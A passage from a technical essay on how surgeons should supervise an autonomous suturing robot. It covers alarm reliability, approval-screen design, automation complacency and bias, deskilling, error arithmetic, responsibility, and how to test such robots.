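People also adjust how much they trust an alarm when it is silent. In an experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010) that Schuler describes, reducing the share of correct alarms from 90% to 70% cut blind compliance by about 25%. Reducing the share of correct silences from 98% to 93% had a similar effect on participants' willingness to trust silence. A few missed deformations might therefore reduce a surgeon's trust in the robot's silence as much as many false prompts would reduce trust in its warnings.

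Attempts to reproduce the cry-wolf effect have had mixed results. Some experimenters found that false alarms mainly reduced responses to later alarms, while others found that they also reduced people's trust that all was well when no alarm sounded. Schuler's pooled data showed no significant difference between people's sensitivity to the two kinds of error. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* reports that nobody has established exactly how the number of alarms relates to alarm fatigue, although most people in the field accept that more alarms make it worse.

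Average response rates also hide different strategies. Some people respond to alarms at about the rate the alarms are correct, which psychologists call probability matching. Others respond to nearly all alarms or nearly none. If 30% of prompts were correct and a surgeon matched that rate without checking them, the surgeon would dismiss 70% of the correct prompts.

Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined 35 results from 20 studies and estimated that an aid less than about 70% reliable is worse than no aid. Wickens and Colcombe warn that people may keep depending on an aid that is less than about 75% reliable even when they would do better to ignore it. Busy people may do this because checking takes effort they need for another task.

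Reliability in those estimates means the share of all judgements that are correct, including decisions not to prompt the surgeon. The 70% figure is therefore a poor target for a replanning trigger. If only 1% of stitches involved real deformation, a trigger that never fired would be 99% reliable but miss every deformation. Designers need to know what share of prompts are correct and what share of deformations the trigger catches.

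None of these experiments involved a surgeon answering a replanning prompt. In Schuler's own experiment, 125 university students kept a drifting circle over a target while looking for human figures in drone images. A surgeon who had stopped believing the prompts could not ignore one at a checkpoint, but could dismiss it or approve the new plan without checking it.

### When checking is worth the effort

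Schuler also sets out when a person should check an alarm. Let *r* be the share of alarms that are correct and *c* the cost of checking one. *G*(true) is how much better it is to act on a correct alarm than to ignore it, and *G*(false) how much better it is to ignore a false alarm than to act on it. If checking always reveals the truth, it is worthwhile when

*c* / *G*(true) < *r* < 1 − *c* / *G*(false)

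If the benefit of following a correct alarm and the benefit of ignoring a false one are each four times the loss from checking, a person should check when between 25% and 75% of alarms are correct. Below this range, it is best to ignore every alarm, and above it, to follow every alarm.

Designers can widen this range by making the replanning prompt easier to check. If a clearer screen reduced the burden of checking to a tenth of each gain, checking would be worthwhile from 10% to 90%. The more harm a missed deformation would cause, the larger *G*(true) is and the lower the range starts. The formula overstates the value of checking in surgery, because looking at a screen does not always reveal the truth.

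The prompt could also show how likely the old plan is to have become bad. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes an experiment in which an aid gave a yes-or-no judgement and showed how certain that judgement was. The aid was accurate enough to be right about 93% of the time with a neutral threshold, but participants made poor use of it. They combined its judgement with their own less efficiently than pairs of people combined their judgements.

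Surgeons may understand a likelihood better as a count of cases than as a percentage. Schuler cites an experiment in which Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) asked 48 physicians to work out the probability of disease after a positive test. The physicians were right in 10% of cases when they received the information as probabilities, and in 46% when they received it as counts of patients. A prompt might therefore show "in 14 of the last 20 cases like this, the old plan no longer fitted" instead of "70% likely". But in Schuler's experiments, people who received likelihood information of either kind adjusted only slightly faster than people who received none.

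Someone would first have to collect those 20 cases and judge them by a standard independent of the trigger. Until then, two alert levels might be less misleading than a precise percentage. The screen could show one message for clear movement and another, offering a repeat scan, for an uncertain measurement.

### The cost of interrupting a surgeon

Interruptions are frequent in robotic surgery even without replanning prompts. Koch, Quartucci and colleagues (2023), in *Associations of flow disruptions with patient, staff, and process outcomes*, observed 61 prostate removals with the da Vinci and counted 20.5 disruptions an hour, including small talk and people opening doors. Only 349 of the 4,027 disruptions clearly broke off a task, or about 1.8 an hour. A prompt that stopped the robot once an hour would increase that rate by more than half.

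Koch and colleagues found no significant link between disruptions and complications, but only two patients had complications during surgery and five afterwards. The data are compatible with no increase in the odds of a complication during surgery, but also with a doubling of those odds for each extra disruption an hour. In *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery*, Wong and Crowe (2023) consider it possible that disruptions are associated with errors.

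Equipment problems did correlate with higher workload. Each additional equipment disruption per hour was associated with a workload rating 4.4 points higher on a 100-point scale for the whole team, and about 17% higher among surgeons. Difficult operations might cause both the disruptions and the higher workload. *A Concern for Intraoperative Distractions and Interference* reports a similar result. Observers rated equipment failures and procedural interruptions among the most disruptive distractions, although they made up only about 7% of the total.

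The surgeons in these studies were operating by hand or through a console. An interruption might be less disruptive for a surgeon supervising a suturing robot, who has no needle to put down, but it might be more disruptive if the surgeon had turned to another task and needed time to work out what the robot had done.

Designers can make interruptions less disruptive by choosing when they occur. STAR's requests already come between stitches, at a natural break in the work. The software could hold less urgent messages until then and combine them into one.

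### Sound, screen, touch and who answers

An audible alert reaches people who are looking elsewhere, but it can also drown out speech. *Human-Caused Sound Distractors and their Impact on Operating Room* (2022) reports that sounds from machines had an average peak of 73.8 decibels, and that both machine sounds and sounds made by people obscured the surgeon's instructions. A loud, repeating tone could make it harder for an assistant to hear the surgeon's answer to the prompt.

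A quieter sound may be acceptable if it remains easy to recognise. *User-Centered Redesign of Monitoring Alarms* tested sounds that Philips had made less harsh, especially for low- and medium-priority alarms. The 77 anaesthesia staff in Zurich found them more pleasant but rated them slightly less effective. These were opinions about familiar monitor alarms, so they don't show whether a surgeon would notice a new sound from a robot.

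A reasonable design would play one short, distinctive tone and show a message where the surgeon is looking, usually on the endoscope image. The message must not cover the tissue. Vibrating controls could alert the surgeon without adding noise, but a surgeon who is supervising may not be holding them. A vibrating pedal or wristband would work without the hand controls, but the assistant would not notice the alert and might reach for the thread just as the robot resumed.

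It matters who answers because, according to Wong and Crowe, the surgeon's separation from the patient and team is the main contributor to disruptions in robotic surgery. The surgeon may have the best picture, but the assistant at the table can see a loose stay suture outside the camera's view. The review *What do nurses experience in communication when assisting in robotic surgery* reports that alerts from the robot and monitors distract from the work and require the team to act immediately.

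One named surgeon should approve or reject the plan, and anyone at the table should be able to pause the robot. Before the robot resumes, the bedside assistant could confirm that the thread is clear and the tissue looks as it does on the screen. This takes a few seconds and adds information that the robot's cameras may not capture.

### What the robot does while it waits

A robot that has stopped moving may still be pulling on a thread or gripping an edge, and steady tension can stretch bowel, restrict its blood supply or pull a stitch through the wall. Each plan in STAR's pig trial took nearly three minutes, or about 40 breaths at 14 breaths a minute.

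Locking the arm's position makes the force vary as the patient breathes. Suppose the bowel moves 3 mm away from the gripper with each breath and resists with 0.3 newtons per millimetre. A locked gripper would add 0.9 newtons to the pull at the far point of every breath. A controller that followed the tissue to keep the force low would avoid this, but it would need a reliable force measurement near the tip, which STAR lacked.

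Letting go can be dangerous too. A released edge may fall out of the camera's view, and a slack thread may let completed stitches loosen. The robot therefore needs a different waiting state for each step:

- Between stitches, it should move the needle tool clear and reduce the thread's tension to the least that keeps the earlier stitches closed.
- With the needle partly through the wall, it should stop driving the needle and keep it aligned with its path. The surgeon can then choose to complete the stitch, reverse the needle or take over.
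- With an edge in a grasper, it should lower the force without opening the jaws, unless the surgeon orders a release.

Engineers would have to test these states on living tissue. The alarm and distraction studies described above did not measure what happens to bowel while a robot waits for approval, and they give no safe waiting time.

The robot should never treat silence as approval. If it continued after 30 seconds without an answer, it could carry out a plan that a surgeon dealing with bleeding had not reviewed. The robot should remain in its waiting state, and the alert should become more urgent if the tension rises or the wait exceeds a tested limit. At that limit, the robot could reduce the load further with a movement the surgeon had approved before the operation.

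Restarting after an automatic stop should also need the surgeon's consent. For a brief slip that corrects itself, the surgeon could consent in advance by accepting a rule at the start of the operation.

### What the approval screen should show

In the earlier example, the robot has placed eight of 20 stitches when the tissue around the ninth site moves 4 mm. A bare screen might read "Tissue has moved. Approve new plan?" above a single button. The surgeon would know that tissue movement had triggered the alert, but not where the tissue had moved or what the software proposed to change. Pressing the button would record the surgeon's consent to a plan they had no way to judge.

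The approval screen would need to show at least the following for the surgeon to make a real judgement. The figures assume a typical error of 0.5 mm along each axis in each snapshot.

| On the screen | In the example | What the surgeon could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new plans drawn on the live image, with completed stitches marked | Hollow circles for the old sites, filled circles for the new ones | A new site off the edge of the bowel, or a gap beside the eighth stitch |
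| Measured change at each marker | 4 mm at one marker, under 1 mm at the others | Local stretching, or a marker that has come loose |
| Uncertainty and age of the measurement | About 2.6 to 5.4 mm, measured 20 seconds ago | A movement that may be within the 3 mm limit, or a scan that is out of date |
| Effect on the join | 13 stitches left instead of 12 | A change in spacing or number that needs a reason |
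| Choices | Use the new plan, keep the old plan, reject both | A way out when neither plan looks right |

The software should draw the plans on live video as well as on its three-dimensional model. The new plan will fit the model because the software calculated both from the same scan, but on live video a registration error can show up as a stitch site beside the edge instead of on it.

In that picture, a site that is too deep or too shallow may still look correct from the camera's direction, so the surgeon also needs a stereo view or a second view from the side. Colour could show where the scan was poor, for example behind an instrument. Otherwise a smooth line across the gap would look as reliable as the rest of the plan.

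A surgeon who rejects both plans needs other options. The next screen could let the surgeon request a new scan, move individual stitches, or take control. No button should be preselected, and each label should name what the robot will do next, because "Place stitch 9 at the new site" is harder to misunderstand than "OK".

A fuller screen takes longer to read, and the tissue may be under load during that time. The software can make up some of this time by showing the measured change and the live image as soon as the trigger fires, while it calculates the new plan. The surgeon could then spend those minutes looking at the bowel, and might find the loose stay suture that caused the movement before the plan is ready.

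## Whether the surgeon catches a wrong plan

A good approval screen lets the surgeon reject a faulty plan, but the surgeon may still approve it. Designers who count on approval to make a suturing robot safe rely on five premises:

1. The trigger fires whenever the tissue has changed enough to spoil the current plan.
2. If the new plan is wrong, the surgeon can see the error.
3. The surgeon looks for errors before approving.
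4. The surgeon has the time and skill to do better than the robot.
5. Rejecting a plan is as easy as accepting it.

If all five always held, no wrong plan would reach the patient, but each holds only some of the time. No published experiment appears to have measured how often surgeons catch a suturing robot's faulty plans, so the evidence has to come from other work, mainly flight simulation, radiology, colonoscopy and radiotherapy.

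### Missed deformations and automation complacency

When the trigger misses a deformation, the surgeon gets no new plan to approve or reject. A surgeon who is watching may still catch the error, as STAR's operator did many times in living pigs. But STAR needed help with every third stitch, which gave its operator a strong reason to watch. Surgeons would have less reason to watch a more reliable robot.

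Automation complacency means monitoring a machine less well because it has usually been right. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that this complacency affects performance. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to notice any that it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed either low or high throughout for some people, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

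After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the changing one. A suturing robot would create similar conditions, since engineers try to make it consistently reliable and STAR takes about an hour to make a join.

The same experiments offer some support for the checkpoint, because people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the field, likewise found complacency when manual tasks competed with the automated one for attention. A hospital could therefore give the supervising surgeon no other work.

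That would help only for a while. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. The simulator sessions were no longer than that, so the two findings are compatible. Bainbridge concludes that an automatic alarm has to detect rare faults. In a suturing robot, that alarm is the replanning trigger, which leaves the problem of who notices when the trigger fails.

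The effect could be larger or smaller in an operation than in the simulator. Surgeons have a patient at stake and know what healthy bowel looks like, which may help them notice a wrong plan. But real deformations may be much rarer than the malfunctions in an experiment, which would make watching for them harder.

### Errors that don't show on the screen

Even a good approval screen can't reveal every fault, such as a stitch site with an artery behind it. Bainbridge raises a more general objection. Designers often automate a decision because a computer can weigh more factors, more quickly and precisely, than a person can. A person then can't check in real time that the computer has followed its rules, and can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. The best reply is that the surgeon can catch errors that come from missing context without repeating the calculation, because the surgeon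 may know facts that the software lacks, such as that a stay suture is loose or that one part of the bowel looks poorly supplied with blood. This doesn't help when the software has measured the depth of the tissue wrongly and the surgeon has no other measurement.

The closest comparison with approving a suture plan is in radiotherapy, where software helps produce a treatment plan, a professional reviews it, and a machine carries it out. Researchers can measure how well reviewers do by planting errors in the plans. *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans to quantify the effectiveness* (Gopan, Smith and colleagues, 2018) did this for reviews by medical physicists. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of chart rounds, meetings where physicians review one another's plans. The reviewers missed 45% of the simulated errors. How many they caught seemed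 to depend on how long they spent on each plan and when in the meeting they reviewed it.

In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) gave five physicists fully automated plans for 20 prostate patients. In five cases, the researchers had entered a wrong prescription or a non-standard safety margin around the target. The physicists had no service request forms, so they couldn't check the entries against the original orders. A surgeon reviewing new stitch sites is in much the same position, because there is no correct plan to compare them with, and the surgeon can catch an error only if the proposed plan itself looks wrong.

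Review still catches many errors. *Development and validation of a checklist*, which concerns automatically generated radiotherapy plans, cites a finding by Ford and colleagues that the physicist's review before treatment is the planning step most likely to detect an error before it affects the patient. That review can still miss nearly half of some kinds of error, so the finding supports keeping it but not assuming that an approved plan is correct.

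Surgeons would probably find some parts of checking a plan easier than physicists do. A plan with a dozen stitch sites is simpler than a map of radiation dose through the pelvis, and a surgeon who has sewn hundreds of joins knows what good spacing looks like. But a physicist works at a desk on a plan that stays the same, while the bowel can move again as the surgeon studies the screen.

### Automation bias

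A surgeon can look carefully at a plan and still defer to it. Automation bias is accepting a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish it from complacency: wrong advice triggers automation bias, while missing advice exposes complacency. A surgeon who overlooks a bulge in the bowel because no prompt has appeared is showing complacency. Approving a stitch site beyond the edge of the bowel because the software proposed it is automation bias.

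A checkpoint protects better against complacency than against bias. The robot has stopped, so the surgeon has no moving needle to follow and can give the screen full attention. But the surgeon sees the software's answer before forming their own.

Dratsch and colleagues tested this situation with mammograms in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, they asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

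In another experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) on brain scans. Each assessed 20 cases with and without AI. In some cases, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there.

| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Same scans rated unremarkable, false AI finding |
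|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

These results are the best evidence for letting only experienced surgeons approve plans, but they don't show that experience is enough to catch a wrong plan. The very experienced radiologists still misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong, which Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America was surprising. The very experienced aneurysm readers weren't swayed, but each percentage in that study is based on only 30 readings.

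The mammography figures probably overstate the harm done by bad advice. The higher percentages come from images with correct suggestions, which may have helped, so the radiologists might have scored below 80% without any suggestions. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. But a lower error rate could make radiologists more likely to accept a wrong suggestion, because they would have less reason to doubt the suggestions if they rarely saw a wrong one.

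Bias should be more likely at a surgical checkpoint than in reading mammograms, because a surgeon can accept a whole suture plan with one tap, while a radiologist has to commit to a rating. However, the surgeon also knows why the robot has stopped, and a prompt about moved tissue may encourage a closer look than a radiologist gives the fortieth mammogram in a series.

### Time and skill to do better

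A surgeon who suspects an error needs to know the state of the tissue to correct it. Bainbridge describes process plant operators who arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to act quickly without this preparation can use only minimal information. A surgeon who answered questions about another patient during the last eight stitches, instead of watching them, is similarly unprepared and has to work out which threads are tight and which edge has swollen, possibly while the open bowel is under tension.

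Bainbridge's best-known argument is that people who stop controlling a process by hand lose skill, including the fine timing of their actions. They usually take over after something has gone wrong, when they need more skill than normal. She also worried that early automated plants were relying on operators who had learned their skills before automation, and that the next generation would lack those skills. Today's surgeons learned to join bowel by hand, but a surgeon who trained on a suturing robot may have sewn few joins without it.

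The most discussed medical evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for spotting polyps. The software was on some days and off on others, so the study could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The uncertainty range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

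The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the result. The patients' age and sex don't explain it either, because the association remained after the researchers adjusted for both. But the number of advanced adenomas found per examination, which matter most for cancer, hardly changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that workload might explain the result, since the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software was introduced. Busier doctors may search less carefully on every examination.

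A longer study found no decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary from October 2025, describes research by Okumura and colleagues that followed doctors for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better, even without the software, and the others stayed about the same. The study covered only one centre, and developers of the software helped to run it. Given both studies, skill loss is plausible but not established, and the effect may depend on how a centre uses the software.

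Both studies measured the ability to spot something on a screen. That is closer to recognising a faulty suture plan than to sewing, so neither study can show how quickly a surgeon would lose sewing skill.

Experience with a robot might also make a surgeon slower to take over. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated vehicle exploring tunnels, with one chance to intervene in each of four runs. Novices intervened earlier than people with more experience, who gave the vehicle longer to solve its own problems. Only five participants were experienced, and none was supervising surgery. Waiting is sensible when the main risk is lost time, as it was in the tunnels, but a surgeon who waits might let a needle tear the bowel.

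### The cost of saying no

A reviewer who recognises an error may still fail to reject it. *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* describes five radiation therapists who reviewed CT scans with planted faults before the scans went to planning software. Four caught and rejected every faulty scan. The fifth named all the errors aloud and understood the danger, but was distracted by activity in the room and approved every scan.

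A surgeon would have more to lose by rejecting a plan than the therapists did. The robot places the next stitch if the surgeon accepts, but after a rejection the team may wait another three minutes for a new plan, or the surgeon finishes by hand. Suppose 10% of new plans are faulty, rising to 20% among plans that give the surgeon a vague doubt. A surgeon who asks for a new plan at every such doubt waits three minutes unnecessarily four times out of five, and may soon stop acting on these doubts.

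Designers can make both buttons equally prominent and require a reason for either choice, which evens out the effort of pressing a button but doesn't remove the delay. It would be more useful to give surgeons a quick way to act on doubt. For example, the surgeon could approve only the next stitch and have the robot scan the remaining edge again before continuing.

### How the errors add up

An invented example shows how trigger errors and approval errors combine. Each operation has 24 stitches, and at 5% of them the tissue has deformed enough to spoil the current plan. The trigger misses 5% of these deformations. When it fires, 10% of the new plans are faulty, and the surgeon approves 30% of those, which is between the average of 13% for the therapists reviewing scans and the 45% from chart rounds.

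In 1,000 operations, the robot places 24,000 stitches, and deformation matters at 1,200. The trigger misses 60 of these. It fires for the other 1,140, which produces 114 faulty plans, and the surgeon passes about 34. The total is 94 uncaught errors. A few operations have more than one, so about 9% of operations contain an uncaught error. As a formula, the share is

1 − [1 − *d*(*m* + (1 − *m*)*fs*)]²⁴

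where *d* is the share of stitches at which deformation matters, *m* the share of deformations that the trigger misses, *f* the share of new plans that are faulty and *s* the share of faulty plans that the surgeon passes.

| Trigger misses | Surgeon passes | Operations with an uncaught error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% of faulty plans | 16.0% |
| 5% | 30% | 9.0% |
| 5% | None | 5.8% |
| 1% | 30% | 4.7% |
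| 1% | 60% | 8.0% |

Approval is worth having in this example, because it reduces the share of affected operations from 16% to 9%. But even with a perfect reviewer, 5.8% of operations would still be affected, because a surgeon can't reject a plan when no prompt appears.

Improving the trigger looks like the better option. Cutting its misses from 5% to 1% lowers the share of affected operations to 4.7% if the surgeon stays equally vigilant. But a designer might achieve this by lowering the threshold, which adds false prompts. If the extra prompts make the surgeon pass 60% of faulty plans, the share rises back to 8%, which removes most of the benefit, and a pass rate of about 69% would remove all of it.

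False prompts can also cause errors directly, which the table leaves out. Suppose the lower threshold triggers a prompt at 10% of the stitches where the old plan was still good, and the surgeon can only accept the new plan or ask for another. If 10% of these unnecessary plans are faulty and the surgeon passes 30% of the faulty ones, about 11% of operations contain an uncaught error, more than with the original trigger, even though the surgeon is just as vigilant. A surgeon who could keep the old plan might avoid some of this harm, but would need to know that it still fitted.

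The example treats errors as independent. In a real operation, bleeding could make the scan worse, hide a stitch site and distract the surgeon all at once.

### When the robot and the surgeon share a faulty image

The surgeon's review catches more of the software's errors only if the surgeon and the software can fail separately. Suppose a fold of tissue covers the true edge of the bowel. The software mistakes the fold for the edge and plans the new stitches along it. The surgeon sees the same picture, makes the same mistake, and approves the stitches because they appear to be in the right place. Careful inspection could even increase the surgeon's confidence, because the plan fits the picture.

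In a similar case from the hazard testing study, physicists had to approve organ outlines that software had drawn on CT scans, some of which had slices missing. None of the physicists noticed the missing slices. One likely reason is that an outline can fit every visible slice even when the scan is incomplete.

Suppose half of the 114 faulty plans in the example come from faulty images that also mislead the surgeon. The surgeon approves all 57 of these and 30% of the other 57, about 74 in all. The share of operations with an uncaught error rises from 9% to 12.6%. A second surgeon looking at the same screen would hardly help. If that surgeon independently approved 30% of the plans with visible errors, the share would fall only to 11.5%.

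A different source of information would help more. If a second camera at another angle revealed 70% of the image faults, the share would return to about 9%. The assistant at the table might also find the fold by touching the bowel with an instrument. The surgeon needs the new information before approving the plan, and its errors must not come from the same calibration or blocked view as the first camera's.

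### Remedies

Planting errors is an established way to train reviewers. The American Association of Physicists in Medicine published a guide to it, *Simulated error training for the physics plan and chart review* (2024), because a physicist may check several plans before coming across a serious problem. Surgeons could train the same way on recorded operations in which some stitch sites had been moved off the bowel or too close to an artery. The sessions would also show which errors surgeons tend to approve.

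Planting errors during real operations is harder to defend. The software would have to block the false plan even if the surgeon approved it, and the test would lengthen the operation. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. The simulator finding that people monitor better when reliability varies doesn't justify making a surgical robot less reliable. Simulated cases outside the operating room avoid these problems, although skills practised there may fade before a real error occurs.

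Another remedy is to have the surgeon mark where the stitches should go before the screen shows the robot's plan. The software would then point out any large difference between the two. The marks would also help researchers measure automation bias, because they would show what the surgeon had chosen before seeing the plan. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in breast imaging, counted a resident's answer as automation bias when it matched the AI's wrong suggestion, though the resident might have given that answer anyway.

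People who answer before consulting an AI may still change their answer afterward. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms and then reconsidered with AI. Some changed their rating because the AI had pointed out something they had missed, which is what a second opinion should do. Others trusted the AI more than themselves. When residents changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. A surgical screen could guard against this by requesting a new scan when the marks and the plan differ, instead of asking the surgeon to choose between them.

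Marking all the remaining stitches would take time. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Marking only the next two sites, or only the corners, would be quicker and would catch large errors, but not a depth error that the surgeon can't see.

Designers could also let the robot handle small shifts itself, leaving the surgeon with fewer but harder decisions. But Bainbridge observed that taking away the easy parts of a task can make the difficult parts harder. The surgeon may rely on routine decisions to stay familiar with the state of the bowel. A display that briefly reports each automatic change could preserve some of that familiarity. No experiment appears to have tested whether surgeons make better decisions when they have fewer to make.

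Regular manual suturing is better supported. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes the benefit of intermittently returning control to the operator as empirically well understood. Bainbridge recommended a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical. A surgeon could sew four of the 24 stitches, including one near each corner where the robot has difficulty. This would maintain the surgeon's skill and let them feel or see how the tissue responds to a needle.

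Having the surgeon sew four stitches per operation might not slow it, because surgeons sewing by teleoperation were faster than STAR in tests on phantoms. The surgeon's stitches would probably be less evenly spaced, and the robot would have to measure the tissue again after each handover. Four stitches per operation may be too few to keep a trainee competent, so residents would still need to complete whole joins by hand.

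A checklist is the easiest safeguard to add. *Development and validation of a checklist* cites several studies in which checklists improved error detection. A short one could have the surgeon check whether every site lies on the bowel in the live image, whether the gap beside the last stitch looks right, and whether the assistant has checked the stay sutures. People can complete such lists without thinking, just as Bainbridge's operators could write down instrument readings without noticing the values. This is harder to do when answering a question requires looking at a different view of the bowel.

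Of these remedies, manual stitches and an independent view have the strongest case, because each gives the surgeon information that the approval screen lacks. Planted errors are most useful for training and for testing how well the other measures work.

### Who is responsible for an approved plan

Suppose a calibration error makes every new stitch 3 mm too shallow. The screen shows the stitch sites on the edge of the bowel, the surgeon checks them carefully and approves them, and the join leaks two days later. The record shows that the surgeon approved the plan, but the surgeon had no way to find the fault.

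There are good reasons to hold the surgeon responsible for the operation. The surgeon chose to use the robot, could have stopped it, and is the person the patient agreed to trust. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* notes that the surgeon, or in some situations the anaesthetist, is ultimately responsible for the patient's safety. Holding one person responsible also avoids confusion about who is in charge. The paper warns that decisions made by an AI model could cause such confusion in the team and dilute the surgeon's authority.

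A surgeon can be in charge without being to blame for every error, because blame normally requires that a person could have known about a problem and done something about it. If the surgeon's approval shifted the blame for a calibration fault to the surgeon, the manufacturer would have less reason to prevent the fault, and surgeons would learn to fear the approval button without getting better at using it. Bainbridge described such monitoring jobs as very boring but very responsible, with no chance to acquire the skills that the responsibility demands.

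A fairer division of responsibility would follow what each party can check. The surgeon would answer for approving a stitch site that was visibly off the bowel, and for starting the robot in a patient for whom it was unsuitable. The manufacturer would answer for depth measurement, calibration and the trigger's error rates, and the hospital for training and for giving the surgeon enough time to review plans. Legal duties may be divided differently, but the approval message could still make the surgeon's part clear by having the surgeon confirm that the sites lie on the edge in the live image, instead of approving "the plan".

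The robot should also record what the screen showed, which warnings were active and how long the surgeon had to decide. Without that record, investigators would know only that someone pressed a button. If nobody in the room can check an important property of the plan and the manufacturer has not measured how often the robot gets it wrong, the surgeon should place those stitches by hand.

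## Testing supervised surgical robots before and during clinical use

A manufacturer can't find out how often a checkpoint fails just by counting the joins that leak. A join may heal even though the trigger missed a deformation, or leak because of a poor blood supply unrelated to the robot. If the tissue never moved far, a good result gives no information about the checkpoint.

Measuring leaks also requires a much larger trial than measuring uncaught errors. In the invented example of 24-stitch operations, 9% of operations contained an uncaught error when a surgeon reviewed the new plans, compared with 16% when every faulty plan passed. Suppose one in five operations with an uncaught error leads to a leak, and another 4% of joins leak for other reasons. The leak rates are then 5.8% and 7.2%. A trial would need about 4,900 operations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference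 at the usual 5% significance level. To detect the difference in uncaught errors instead, it would need about 350 in each group.

Patient outcomes still matter, because a checkpoint that catches errors but doesn't reduce harm may not be worth the delay. In *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from an American society of surgeons, Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) likewise want evidence that software that highlights anatomy during gallbladder removal reduces bile duct injuries, as well as evidence that it recognises the anatomy.

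### What to measure

| Measure | What to count | How a good figure could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Missed deformations | Harmful changes that bring no prompt, as a share of all harmful changes | The test included only large, obvious movements |
| False prompts | Prompts given while the old plan was still good, per operation and as a share of all prompts | The threshold is so high that the trigger rarely fires |
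| Time to respond | Seconds from the prompt to the surgeon's decision | The surgeon approves without looking |
| Wrong plans approved | Faulty plans approved, as a share of faulty plans shown | The faults were easy to see |
| Successful takeovers | Joins the surgeon finishes safely, as a share of all cases that needed a takeover | The count leaves out takeovers that should have happened but didn't |
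| Workload | The surgeon's rating, and performance on a small second task | The surgeon has stopped paying attention |
| Time added | Minutes spent measuring, planning and waiting for an answer, recorded separately | The team skipped some of the checks |

A team could improve almost any of these figures by making another worse, so a study should report all seven. The first two and the fourth also need a reference independent of the robot, such as a second measuring system or a panel of surgeons who haven't seen the software's output.

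There is no agreed way to report how well a plan fits the tissue. Guzman and colleagues note that regulators lack standard measures of registration performance, and that the problem is harder in general surgery, where organs deform. Until a standard exists, target registration error at the next stitch site is a sensible figure to publish.

### What small samples allow

If *n* operations all succeed, the highest failure rate that remains plausible is

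*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is a one-sided 95% bound. A robot with a failure rate above *p* would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all *n* operations without a failure.

| Successes without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

SRT-H succeeded on all eight gallbladders, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 31%. All four of STAR's pigs survived, which is compatible with a death rate of up to 53%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 operations without a failure or death, or 473 operations if there is one.

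Counting individual tasks instead of whole organs doesn't lower the bound on failures per organ. SRT-H completed 17 tasks on each gallbladder, or 136 in total, which gives an upper bound of 2.2% on the failure rate per task if the tasks are independent. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in the 17 tasks on an organ is 31%, the same figure as before.

Tasks in the same operation are not independent anyway, because they share the same anatomy, camera calibration and surgeon. If an operation has *m* stitches and *ρ* is the correlation between stitches in the same operation, *N* stitches carry roughly as much information as

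*N* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. With 24 stitches per operation and a correlation of 0.1, the 240 stitches in ten operations are worth about 73.

These bounds apply only to conditions like those in the test. Three hundred successes in slim patients with healthy bowel would not rule out a high failure rate in patients with swollen or scarred bowel.

### Recordings and phantoms

The cheapest test is to replay recorded operations. The software makes a suture plan from an early part of the video, and experienced surgeons mark when that plan would no longer be good enough. The team then runs the replanning trigger on the video and compares the timing of its prompts with the surgeons' marks. The recordings used to test the trigger must come from different patients than those used to set its threshold, and preferably from a different hospital. Replay can't show whether a new plan would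 have worked, because the tissue in the video moves as it did in the original operation, whatever the software proposes.

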